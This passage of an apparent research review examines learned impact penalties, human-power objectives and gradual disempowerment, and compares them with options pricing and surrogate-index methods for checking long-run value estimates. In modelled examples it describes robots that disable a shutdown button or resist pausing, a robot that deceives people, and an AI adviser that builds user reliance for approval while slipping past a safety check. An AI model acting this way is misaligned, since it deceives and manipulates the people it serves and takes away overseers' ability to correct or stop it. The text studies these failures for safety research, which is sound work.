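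Other cases look more like managing people. In Heitzig and Potham's example of a pill that causes a permanent coma, a robot with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ lets a person with 100 options have the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would probably approve, but the same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice that leaves someone with few options, including choices people make after careful thought.

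The robot may also gain by deceiving people. In another example, two people each do best by holding firm if the other gives way. If both have accurate beliefs, one is certain to reach their goal and the other reaches theirs a third of the time. If the robot makes each believe that the other will hold firm, both give way and each succeeds three quarters of the time. The robot prefers this outcome because power is more equal.

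Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This isn't very convincing, since the dispute is about whether the measure captures what matters about power. They also propose a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what others actually do. That would address this example, but not false beliefs about anything else. A better defence is that the robot gains nothing by changing what people want, because the measure counts all possible goals and ignores the actual ones.

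The off-switch is again the hardest case. In both papers the robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently, and usually leaves a pause button working. The 2026 paper gives an example where a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. It finds that the robot allows pausing if it expects to be paused less than about 1/11 of the time. But the proof states power in bits and then uses $y^{-\xi\eta}$ where the objective requires $2^{-\xi\eta y}$. With the correct expression and $\xi\eta = 1$, the robot allows pausing only if

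$$\gamma_r\, p\,(2^d - 1) < 1,$$

where $p$ is the share of time it expects to be paused and $d$ is the number of bits its help adds. For $d = 10$ the limit is about 0.1%, not 9%. A robot that merely doubles a person's options ($d = 1$) would always allow pausing. So the more useful the robot estimates itself to be, the less it tolerates interruption, and an inflated estimate of its usefulness would have the same effect.

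Heitzig and Potham also describe a more modest use of the measure, as a limit on a robot that otherwise serves somebody's actual goals. An action is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right] \ge -\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The right-hand side is the value of keeping human power at today's level forever. This is closer to an impact penalty, since the robot has no reason to increase anyone's power beyond that level. However, if human power will decline whatever the robot does, there may be no permissible action. And because each decision is judged against the level of power at that time, any decline the model didn't predict lowers the standard for every later decision.

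## Would a learned value register a slow shift of power in society?

In the experiments on impact penalties, harm happens at a particular moment, such as when a vase breaks or an assistant traps a bystander behind a box. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss with no such moment. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually improves and spreads, without a sudden leap in its abilities.

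Institutions have so far depended on people. A state that needs its citizens' work has a reason to serve them, and a culture whose members stopped working would not have lasted. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to weaken as AI replaces human labour, produces more of the culture people consume and takes over more government work. If people lost influence in one area, they would then find it harder to keep it in others, because economic power shapes politics and public opinion, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend.

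### Who would lose influence, and could they regain it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts many of these pressures but predicts that they would concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. Even without wages, some people would own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to coordinate. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

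Defenders of the argument reply that companies and states build and deploy most AI systems, and that a system can serve such an organisation faithfully without serving the people in it. The essay itself sketches a version of the argument that its author finds more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 AI companies compete, and people who let AI pursue worthless projects gain an advantage over those who don't. Those who gain the advantage then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, while the people who object own a shrinking share of the economy.

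In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People threatened by new technology have organised against it, from the Luddites who attacked textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss less likely. The criticism is fair, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and warns that conflict over AI could be highly disruptive.

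These disputes affect what an impact measure should count. If power concentrates, the sum of everyone's attainable value can rise even as most people's falls. For example, if attainable value drops from 1 to 0.1 for 99 of 100 people and rises from 1 to 200 for the last, the total more than doubles. Measures that give most weight to the people with the fewest options would avoid treating this as a gain.

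### What would the value function need?

Option value suits this problem well in principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. Whether people could restore their influence depends on which future states they can still reach. The paper also distinguishes people's influence at a given time from the chance that they will lose it permanently. A designer could use present influence as the reward, so that the value function estimates how much influence people will have from then on. This estimate could fall long before present influence does, for instance if a government still makes its own decisions but has stopped training anyone who could make them without AI.

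To learn such a value function, the designer would need:

- **Institutional variables in the state.** Election results and budget totals don't show whether officials could still do without AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes more direct indicators, such as how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long experts in prevention stay in their posts.
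- **Histories in which people lost influence.** Some of them should also show people trying to regain it.
- **A horizon of years.** At the discount factors tested in impact penalties so far, an effect ten years away has almost no weight.
- **A comparison that doesn't move with the trend.** Otherwise, each year's decline becomes part of the next year's normal.

Nobody has settled what the institutional variables should measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even within military AI. One of the research priorities it takes from Kulveit and colleagues is to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence.

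A value function can easily confuse good outcomes with the power to guarantee them. Suppose an official always follows an AI adviser's recommendations, and the adviser has always been right. A value function trained on these records would rate the official's position highly, because good outcomes followed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) instead measures what a person can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends. An official who always complies can't guarantee a good decision, because the outcome depends entirely on the adviser. To register this dependence, the value function would have to account for how the adviser might behave, as well as how it has behaved so far.

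Suitable histories are also scarce. Daily data on 200 countries over 50 years would come to fewer than four million steps, compared with the billion that Park and colleagues gave their simulated robots, and on most of those days the balance of power would not change. A value function trained on these histories would probably also overestimate how often people could regain lost influence once AI could do their work. In the past, people had a way to regain it because rulers and employers needed large numbers of workers.

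### Ten thousand small losses

Even with good data, the value function would have to detect very small effects. Imagine that a company's AI agent takes over decisions from people one at a time, and that each takeover reduces what people could attain by 0.01%. After 10,000 such actions,

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

of the original value remains, so people have lost 63%.

Suppose the network estimates the difference between acting and doing nothing with an independent, normally distributed error. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 1% of the current value, which would be a good result over a long horizon. If the true effect $\delta$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, AUP's absolute-value penalty averages about

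$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\delta = 0.01\%$, the last term is 0.00005. A harmless action receives an average penalty of about 0.8% from the errors alone, and a harmful action's penalty is only 0.005% larger. The difference is this small because the penalty takes an absolute value. A small true loss makes the estimated losses slightly larger and the estimated gains slightly smaller, and because both count as impact, the two changes almost cancel.

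Other ways of adding up the estimates do better. The table sums the estimates for all 10,000 actions, each as a percentage of the value at the time of that action.

| What the measure counts | Amount the true losses add | Typical random variation in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in either direction | 0.4% | 60% |
| Losses only | 50% | 58% |
| Losses minus gains | 100% | 100% |

A measure that counts only losses, like relative reachability, is therefore much more sensitive to small harms than AUP's absolute value. But even the signed total, which lets random gains and losses cancel, doesn't reliably detect the harm here. Over 10,000 actions it averages 0.01% per action, with a standard error of 0.01%, so about one in six harmless sequences of that length would look at least as bad. The designer would need 40,000 actions for the average to reach two standard errors, and by then people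 would have lost 98% of what they could attain.

Correlated errors make this worse. If the errors for any two actions have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average over $n$ actions is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 0.1%, ten times the effect, and further actions cannot bring it below that level. A frozen network's errors are likely to be much more correlated than this, because it makes the same error each time it evaluates the same kind of action. If the agent replaces 10,000 similar human approvals, the network's 10,000 estimates are in effect a single measurement of the harm.

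### Losses that no single action causes

Exact values would eliminate this noise, but a penalty based on the stepwise baseline would still miss some losses. If other organisations reduce people's attainable value by 5% a year, it falls equally whether or not the agent acts, so the penalty doesn't include the fall. After 20 years, people have 36% of the value they started with, and an agent that contributed nothing to the loss has received no penalty. This is fair to the agent, but the penalties don't show how far people's influence has declined.

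The stepwise baseline also does not count losses that are already under way. Suppose an agent takes over a ministry's forecasts, and over the next five years the ministry's analysts leave or lose their skills. The agent should receive the whole penalty when it takes over. If the value function underestimates the later loss then, no later penalty corrects the mistake, because by the third year the analysts would keep leaving even if the agent did nothing that day.

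In the version of AUP that doesn't divide by current value, the penalty for the same percentage loss also shrinks as people's position gets worse. Cutting attainable value by 1% adds 1 point to the penalty when that value is 100, but only 0.36 points when it has fallen to 36.

The starting-state baseline would register all of these losses, but it would also give the agent a reason to prevent elections, inventions and reforms. A fixed baseline seems better suited to helping a human overseer check whether influence is declining than to penalizing an agent's actions.

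A threshold creates a further problem when many agents act. Suppose 100 companies each decide whether to hand their last human-run controls to AI, and people can still reverse course if no more than 60 companies hand them over. If each company independently has an 80% chance of handing over its controls, people will almost certainly lose the ability to reverse course. But one company's decision makes a difference only if exactly 60 of the other 99 hand over their controls, and the chance of that is about 1 in 200,000. An exact penalty would therefore penalize each company's agent for only 1/200,000 of the loss, and all 100 penalties would add up to only 0.05% of it.

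Each of these tiny penalties is correct, given what the other companies are likely to do. If the chance were 60% instead of 80%, one company's decision would matter 8% of the time and the penalty would be substantial. So the penalty nearly disappears when most companies are very likely to make the same decision and the loss is most certain.

If the same AI model runs in many of the companies, a designer could compare a world in which every copy acts with one in which none does. This comparison would show the full loss in the example, but it wouldn't cover companies that use other models.

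### When could it work?

With exact values and no threshold, small losses add up. If a company's agent is penalized for each 0.01% reduction, its total penalty will be large by the time it has taken control of 10,000 decisions. This might not stop the agent, because each decision might bring enough reward to outweigh its own small penalty.

More accurate estimates would help a lot. If the errors were 0.1% instead of 1%, and still independent, the signed average would reach two standard errors after 400 actions, when people had lost only 4%.

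Detecting the decline is easier than working out which actions caused it. After the 10,000 takeovers, people's attainable value has fallen from 100 to 37. If the network can estimate each of these levels to within 1%, comparing them shows the loss clearly, even though the network can't measure the effect of any single takeover. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes a similar approach, using methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies to infer disempowerment before the worst effects occur. The comparison would be less reliable if society changed so much that the network's errors changed too.

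The best argument for a learned value is that it could register danger before people lose any influence. Take a society that can be independent, dependent on AI or locked in. People have an influence of 1 per year until lock-in, and none afterwards. An independent society stays that way unless some action makes it dependent. A dependent one has a 10% chance each year of becoming locked in and a 10% chance of becoming independent again. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, independence has a value of 100. The value of dependence, $V_d$, satisfies

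$$V_d = 1 + 0.99\,(0.1 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.8\,V_d),$$

which gives about 52. An action that makes the society dependent therefore reduces the value by 48%, although people have as much influence that year as before. At the daily discount factor of 0.996 from the AUP gridworlds, the reduction would be only about 3%.

Bootstrapping can combine data on one country's gradual move into dependence with data on another's lock-in, provided that the state representation describes both in comparable terms. The training data therefore needn't contain a complete history of one society moving from independence to lock-in.

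The result depends heavily on the chance of recovery. Becoming dependent reduces the value by 24% if a dependent society has a 30% chance of recovering each year, and by 83% if the chance is 1%. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests a low chance, because people who are no longer needed have little leverage, while Jedlička's suggests a higher one. A value function trained on data with the wrong recovery rate would reproduce that error in every penalty, even if it fitted the data well.

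### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and another rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

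Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message the AI wrote and then regretting it.

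Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Different users may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

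Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so their approval may be a poor guide to their long-run interests. A value function with approval as its reward could treat growing dependence as an improvement.

The study is limited evidence of gradual disempowerment. It covers only one company's chatbot, and it rates each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person becomes more dependent over time. On a four-level scale, the AI ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, which is good enough for broad patterns but not for precise rates.

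The study also differs from a measure of option value because Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's beliefs, judgments and actions go wrong, and don't count the loss of a skill in itself. By their definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. An option-value measure would count that loss if GPS might fail. They describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural, since it narrows what people can do to influence society.

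### Influence gained through advice

Oberman's model describes how one person could grow more dependent on an AI adviser. The person follows the adviser's recommendation a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. In each round the adviser either answers as helpfully as possible or sends a slightly less helpful message that closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between the current $\varepsilon$ and full reliance. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, which rises with reliance because people who defer to an adviser question its answers less.

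In the numerical example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1. With $\eta = 0.01$, it then raises approval by 0.01 in each later round, and the adviser discounts future approval by a factor of 0.95 per round. For a message sent in the first round, the discounted gains total 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, and 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is more. So adding one round to a 15-round session changes the adviser's best strategy from never building reliance to building it.

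If the relationship has no end and the person's reliance on the adviser never fades, the adviser keeps building that reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice 47% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the adviser keeps building reliance for 229 rounds, until the person follows its advice 90% of the time.

Oberman proves that a natural safety check would never detect this shift. The check limits how much one message can change the person's behaviour, and the limit rises with how much they currently rely on the adviser. Every message passes automatically, while reliance keeps growing. A fixed limit would miss the shift too, because a message can increase reliance by recommending exactly what the person was already going to do.

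An exact value function could do better if its state included reliance. In the example, the share of value that the person can guarantee is $1-\varepsilon$, so the first message that builds reliance reduces it by 1%. A stepwise comparison with a plain answer would show this drop immediately. If the state left out reliance, even a value function that fit the data perfectly would show no difference between the message and the plain answer.

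Oberman avoids the moving baseline by comparing the person's position with what they could have attained at the start without an adviser. The difference includes both the reliance and any lasting changes that the advice has already caused. Capping reliance limits future losses, and clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither reverses those lasting changes.

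The model is purely mathematical and uses no data on real users. It keeps the person's goals fixed and leaves out the loss of skills through disuse. Its guarantees apply to one relationship at a time. Oberman points out that the people who set a cap for a whole society would be using AI advisers too, so the cap might not stay independent of those advisers.

### A simulation of institutional decline

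Sahoo's simulation comes closest to modelling a slow change in institutions. It assumes that AI systems draw attention to visible crises, so governments neglect long-term work and delegate more decisions to AI. Human capacity $C$, the ability to challenge and change AI recommendations, follows

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - 0.08\,D_t - 0.09\,U_t),$$

where each step is a year, $D_t$ is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and $U_t$ is 1 if human capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Under full delegation, with capacity unused, 17% of it disappears each year. Sahoo finds that capacity falls below the point of no return after 15–20 years. With slower assumed rates of 3% and 2% this takes 40–50 years, and with 15% for both it takes 8–12 years.

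The equation guarantees that all three settings end the same way, though Sahoo treats this as evidence that the result is robust. The factor in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can't grow, and it shrinks as long as any decisions are delegated. Jedlička criticises this kind of model, which has no feedback in the other direction. The printed equation also can't produce the recovery in capacity that Sahoo reports under the strongest reforms.

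The assumed rates come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss, and some of the conversions are doubtful. For example, one source reports that people's ability to correct an AI system falls by 10–15% a month, but the paper cites it for a loss of 10–15% a year. Compounded over a year, the monthly rate would give a loss of 72–86%.

The paper's historical test covers US federal spending on prevention, which Sahoo says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Spending is only a rough guide to institutional capacity, and the test doesn't isolate any effect of AI. Sahoo acknowledges that one country isn't enough, that the rates are uncertain and that real institutions can change suddenly.

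The simulation still helps show how fast a penalty would have to work. A decline of 17% a year is about 0.05% a day. If people's attainable value fell at that rate and daily estimates had independent errors of 1%, the average daily loss would take about four years to reach two standard errors, and by then more than half of the capacity would be gone. At the slowest assumed rates, reaching that threshold would take 55 years, longer than the 40–50 years to the point of no return. Comparing estimated levels a year apart would show the faster decline within the first year.

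None of these three studies calculates a learned impact penalty, and none of the experiments with AUP, relative reachability, future-task rewards or human power includes an institution that changes over years. Turner and colleagues (2020) give content recommenders that radicalise their users as an example of a side effect to prevent, but they tested their method only in SafeLife. A simulation like Sahoo's would be an easy place to begin, if it also allowed people to resist and institutions to recover.

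## How can an estimate of long-run value be checked before the long run arrives?

Traders and economists also act on estimates of the distant future, and both have ways to test those estimates early. Finance is the closer match to an impact penalty because an option's price is an optimal value function.

### Pricing an option by regression

A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. If the holder can do this on any of several dates, the option's value depends on the best choice at each date. Selling now pays a known amount, while waiting is worth the payoff the holder can expect later. A single simulated price path can't show the value of waiting, because a real holder doesn't know how the path will continue.

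*Valuing American Options by Simulation* (Longstaff and Schwartz, 2001) uses regression to estimate the value of waiting to exercise an option. The method simulates many price paths and works backwards from the last date, fitting a curve at each date that predicts the later payoff from the current price. The curve averages over the paths, so it uses only what a holder would know at the time.

The tutorial *Pricing American Options by LSMC Method* recomputes their small example, which has eight paths. The share starts at 1.00, the holder may sell it for 1.10 on any of three dates, and a payment loses about 6% of its value for each period of delay. Three of the paths are enough to show the method:

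| Path | Price at date 1 | Price at date 2 | Price at date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.34 |

At date 2, the price is below 1.10 on five of the eight paths. A quadratic curve fitted to those five gives the value of waiting at price $x$ as

$$-1.070 + 2.983x - 1.814x^2.$$

On path 3 the estimated value of waiting is 0.046, more than the 0.03 from selling, so the holder waits. On path 4 it is 0.118, less than the 0.13 from selling, so the holder sells. Waiting would have paid more on path 4, since the 0.18 available at date 3 was worth 0.170 at date 2, but the holder couldn't have known that.

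Under the same procedure at date 1, the holder sells on four paths, including 4 and 8. The average discounted payoff over all eight paths is then 0.114, which is an estimate of the attainable value. An ordinary rollout under a fixed policy of always waiting until date 3 gives an average of only 0.056.

Unlike Q-learning, the method uses the fitted curve only to decide when to sell. The target for the next regression is the resulting payoff, not the curve's own estimate, so errors in the curve don't pass directly from date to date, though they can still lead to poor decisions. Because the curve replaces a table of every possible state, Longstaff and Schwartz could apply the method to an interest-rate option in a model with 20 random factors.

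Path 8 shows a weakness in letting a path's own outcome influence the estimate used to decide on it. At date 1 the estimated value of waiting is 0.153, so the holder sells for 0.22. But path 8 is one of the five paths in that regression, and its later payoff of zero lowered the estimate. A regression on the other four paths gives 0.224, and on that estimate the holder should wait. Leaving each path out of its own regression changes no other decision, but it lowers the price from 0.114 to 0.089.

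*Leave-one-out least squares Monte Carlo algorithm* (2018) uses this correction for what it calls look-ahead bias, and gives several examples in which the original method overvalues options. With many paths, the bias is proportional to the ratio of fitted coefficients to paths. The example here exaggerates the problem because its ratio is 3 to 5. A learned value function needs the same precaution, because checking it on the episodes it was trained on would make it look too accurate.

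### A floor and a ceiling

Applying a selling rule to fresh paths gives a lower bound on the true price, apart from sampling error, because no rule can earn more on average than the best one. Choosing the best date on each path with hindsight gives an upper bound. On the eight paths, this pays 0.124 on average. The upper bound is usually too high, because much of the extra payoff comes from luck that no real holder could foresee.

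Primal-dual methods lower the ceiling by charging the holder for luck. They start from any guess at the value function. The luck in one step is the discounted value of the state that came up, minus the average over the states that could have come up. Let $h_t$ be the discounted payoff from selling at date $t$, $M_t$ the total luck up to then, and $\tau$ the date chosen by some rule that doesn't use the future. Then

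$$\mathbb{E}[h_\tau] \;\le\; \text{price} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t\,(h_t - M_t)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the true price because the charge for luck averages zero. The charge doesn't change what a holder without foresight can expect to earn, so the most that holder can expect is still the true price, and a holder with foresight can expect at least as much.

Suppose someone can take 0.6 now or toss a coin that gives 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The best choice is to take 0.6, since the toss averages 0.5, but a person who knew how the coin would land would average 0.8. With a correct value function, the charge subtracts 0.5 for the good luck of heads and adds 0.5 for the bad luck of tails. Tossing is then worth 0.5 either way, so the person takes 0.6 even with foresight, and the ceiling equals the true value. If the value function wrongly values heads at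 0.4 instead of 1, the charge for heads is only 0.2 and the ceiling rises to 0.7. A bad value function therefore widens the bracket, which still contains the true value.

For attainable utility, a lower bound on $V^*_i$ is easy to get by running the agent's best policy for an auxiliary reward in a simulator and averaging the total reward. An upper bound takes more work, because the simulator must be able to restart from any state, average over the possible next states, and replay the same random events under different actions. One must also find the best plan given knowledge of those random events. An option holder has three dates to choose from, but an agent with five actions has about 95 trillion possible plans over 20 steps. In a small world, one can work backwards from the last step to find the best plan without listing them all.

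An impact penalty compares two values, so the bracket on their difference is as wide as their two brackets combined. If acting has a value between 18 and 22 and doing nothing has one between 78 and 83, the loss is between 56 and 65, which is precise enough. But if acting has a value between 79 and 82 and doing nothing has one between 80 and 83, the result could be anything from a gain of 2 to a loss of 4. Detecting small losses would require much tighter brackets.

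The bracket also depends on the simulator being accurate. In finance, it contains the right price under an assumed model of share prices, but the market may not follow that model. Nobody has a trusted simulator of a government ministry. A game like SafeLife is its own exact simulator, so someone could bracket AUP's auxiliary values there, though nobody seems to have done it.

### Nine years from six quarters

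Economists rarely have a trusted simulator of society either. Instead they combine a recent experiment with older records. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, consider an experiment that has measured only short-term outcomes, called surrogates, and a separate set of records that contains both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. From the records they learn the surrogate index,

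$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\right],$$

which predicts the long-term outcome $Y$ from the surrogates $S$ and a person's earlier characteristics $X$. They then compare the average index of people who received the treatment with that of people who didn't. The difference equals the long-term effect under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same earlier characteristics, treatment is as good as random.
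- **Surrogacy:** once one knows the surrogates and earlier characteristics, knowing who was treated says nothing more about the long-term outcome.
- **Comparability:** the same surrogates and characteristics predict the same long-term outcome in the records as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California with nine years of follow-up data. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those 36 quarters. They hid the later Riverside outcomes and learned the index from 13,725 people in three other places, without using data on who had received training there.

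| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect, while the index for the same quarters came within 0.3 points of it. Athey and colleagues explain that an index built from all 36 quarters should reproduce the experimental result of 6.4 exactly, but the last row of their table gives 5.8. So either the close match at six quarters is partly luck, or the index was calculated in some way that differs from the description.

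Because the long-term outcomes were available, the assumptions could also be tested. Surrogacy looked plausible, since treatment had almost no remaining effect on the long-term outcome once six quarters of surrogates were accounted for. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early records, by about 1.1 points. The index's estimate of the treatment effect still held because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels when the control group is subtracted from the treated group, as a shared error does in an AUP penalty.

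These tests require the long-term outcomes. Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets alone can't contradict the assumptions, and their calculations show that most of the estimate's apparent precision comes from those assumptions. Without surrogacy, the effect could lie anywhere between −18.6 and 12.4 points, and without comparability, between −7.6 and 19.4.

### What the surrogates leave out

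Surrogacy is close to what a value function requires of its state. In the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, an action can affect the estimate only through the immediate reward and the next state. If the action also affects the future through something the state omits, the estimate misses that effect, just as a surrogate index misses effects that bypass its surrogates. Comparability corresponds to the requirement that the world behaves as it did in the training data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states both as conditions on the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes, which must be the same in treated and untreated groups and the same across experiments.

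An index can mispredict a treatment's long-run effect even when it measures every route by which the treatment works. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that can be read as being about motivation. Motivated people find work sooner and keep it longer. In past records, one extra point of early employment therefore goes with two extra points in the long run, one from the early job and one from the motivation behind it. A programme that places people in jobs adds the first point but not the second, so an index learned from those records predicts twice the true effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for such hidden causes.

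A value function for society could make this mistake about the ministry whose analysts leave after an AI agent takes over its forecasts. In past records, good forecasts are correlated with good recovery from crises, because both depend on skilled analysts. The forecasts stay good after the analysts leave, so if the value function's state includes the forecasts but not the analysts, its estimate would not fall.

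### How surrogates have done since

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Facebook and YouTube found exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking for a random group of users, impressions were up by about 0.4% after a month, but after two years those users were less active than others. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, it lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks but had gained watch time by three months.

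Predicting the sign of an effect is also much easier than predicting its size. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, several methods based on observational data gave biased long-term estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts agreed that an index usually works only for experiments of the same kind, and that validating one requires at least some long experiments.

Platforms also end clearly harmful experiments early, so they have less evidence about how harm develops. An impact measure would have the same problem, because a responsible overseer would also stop harmful actions. The problem would be worse in that case, since harmful actions are the ones the measure has to estimate accurately.

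*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that a correct prediction in one trial doesn't imply correct predictions in others, and proposes studying the distribution of errors across many trials. The GAIN result comes from a single trial.

Chen asked whether a check can catch a bad index in time. The check compares the index with a second estimate that uses the long-term outcomes already known for a few customers. In simulations with 10,000 customers, 20% of them with known outcomes, the check missed the problem on most datasets when between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, even though failures of that size made the index's confidence intervals useless. With 100,000 customers, the range was between 3% and 16%.

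The same thing happened with data from a real email campaign with 64,000 customers. The index was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time, but the check detected the problem in 11% of the random splits of the data. The check did detect the problem in an advertising dataset with 14 million users. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence unless we know how large an error it could have detected.

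### Exact values in small worlds

The simplest way to check a learned impact estimate is to compare it with the correct answer in an environment small enough to compute that answer directly. With 10,000 states, five actions and γ = 0.996, reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes about 1,150 passes through the table of state-action values, or about 58 million updates per auxiliary reward, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The comparison should cover the value of acting, the value of doing nothing, and the difference between them. It should also include states that only harmful actions lead to, because a well-behaved agent would rarely visit them.

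Park and colleagues compared learned values with exact ones, state by state, for an ordinary task in their combination lock environment, and found large errors despite a low training loss. Krakovna and colleagues had both exact values and a network's estimates for the same impact measure, but compared only the agents' behaviour. Nobody seems to have published a state-by-state comparison for an impact penalty.

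Passing the test would show that the network and its training can produce accurate penalties at that horizon when the data are good, but not that they would still do so in a world with billions of states. A failure would be more informative, because a method that can't learn the values in a small world is unlikely to learn them in a large one.

### Long rollouts from random states

In a larger world with a simulator, one can randomly sample states the agent visits and run long simulations from them. If the policy is fixed, such as doing nothing, the average result is the correct value to check the estimate against. For an attainable value, the average is only the lower bound of the option-pricing bracket. Results well below the estimate suggest that either the estimate is too high or the auxiliary policy performs poorly. Results that match the estimate don't rule out that a better policy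 could achieve more.

Measuring the value of a single state to within 0.1 can take thousands of rollouts, but estimating the average error over many states takes only one rollout from each, because the noise averages out across them.

The results can be used to correct the average learned value, with a method like Chen's second estimate, which belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference. The simplest version takes the average learned value over all states and adds the average of rollout value minus learned value over the sampled states. Suppose the learned penalties for 100,000 actions average 4. For 400 of those actions, chosen at random, the rollout penalty is higher than the learned one by 1 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The corrected average is 5, with a standard error of 0.5. The correction works even if the network is poor, but it is less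 precise.

The method requires a random sample. Chen found that it fails when the known outcomes come from the earliest customers and the effect changes later, so rollouts from early in training would be a bad guide to a finished agent. The method is also less reliable when events are rare. On a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 85% of the time. If a network misses a disaster in one action out of 1,000, 400 random rollouts have a 67% chance of containing no such action.

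Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for learned safety costs, but there seems to be no such study for impact penalties. To compute the side-effect score in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley already run the board for 1,000 steps without the agent, so it would be fairly easy to test whether actions with a high AUP penalty are the ones that destroy green patterns. The result would show whether the penalty is useful even if its values are inaccurate.

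### Do different horizons agree?

If value estimates are correct, then for any number of steps $n$, the discounted rewards from the next $n$ steps plus the discounted estimate for the state reached should equal, on average, the estimate for the starting state. In the earlier example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and its estimate is still 12 below the true value of 250 at γ = 0.996.

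| Steps compared | Gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 11.8 |

Multiplying the one-step gap by 250 would in principle recover the error of 12, but it would also multiply any noise by 250. At 100 steps the multiplier is only 3, so a log of moderate length can be enough to detect an error that would otherwise take a very long rollout to measure.

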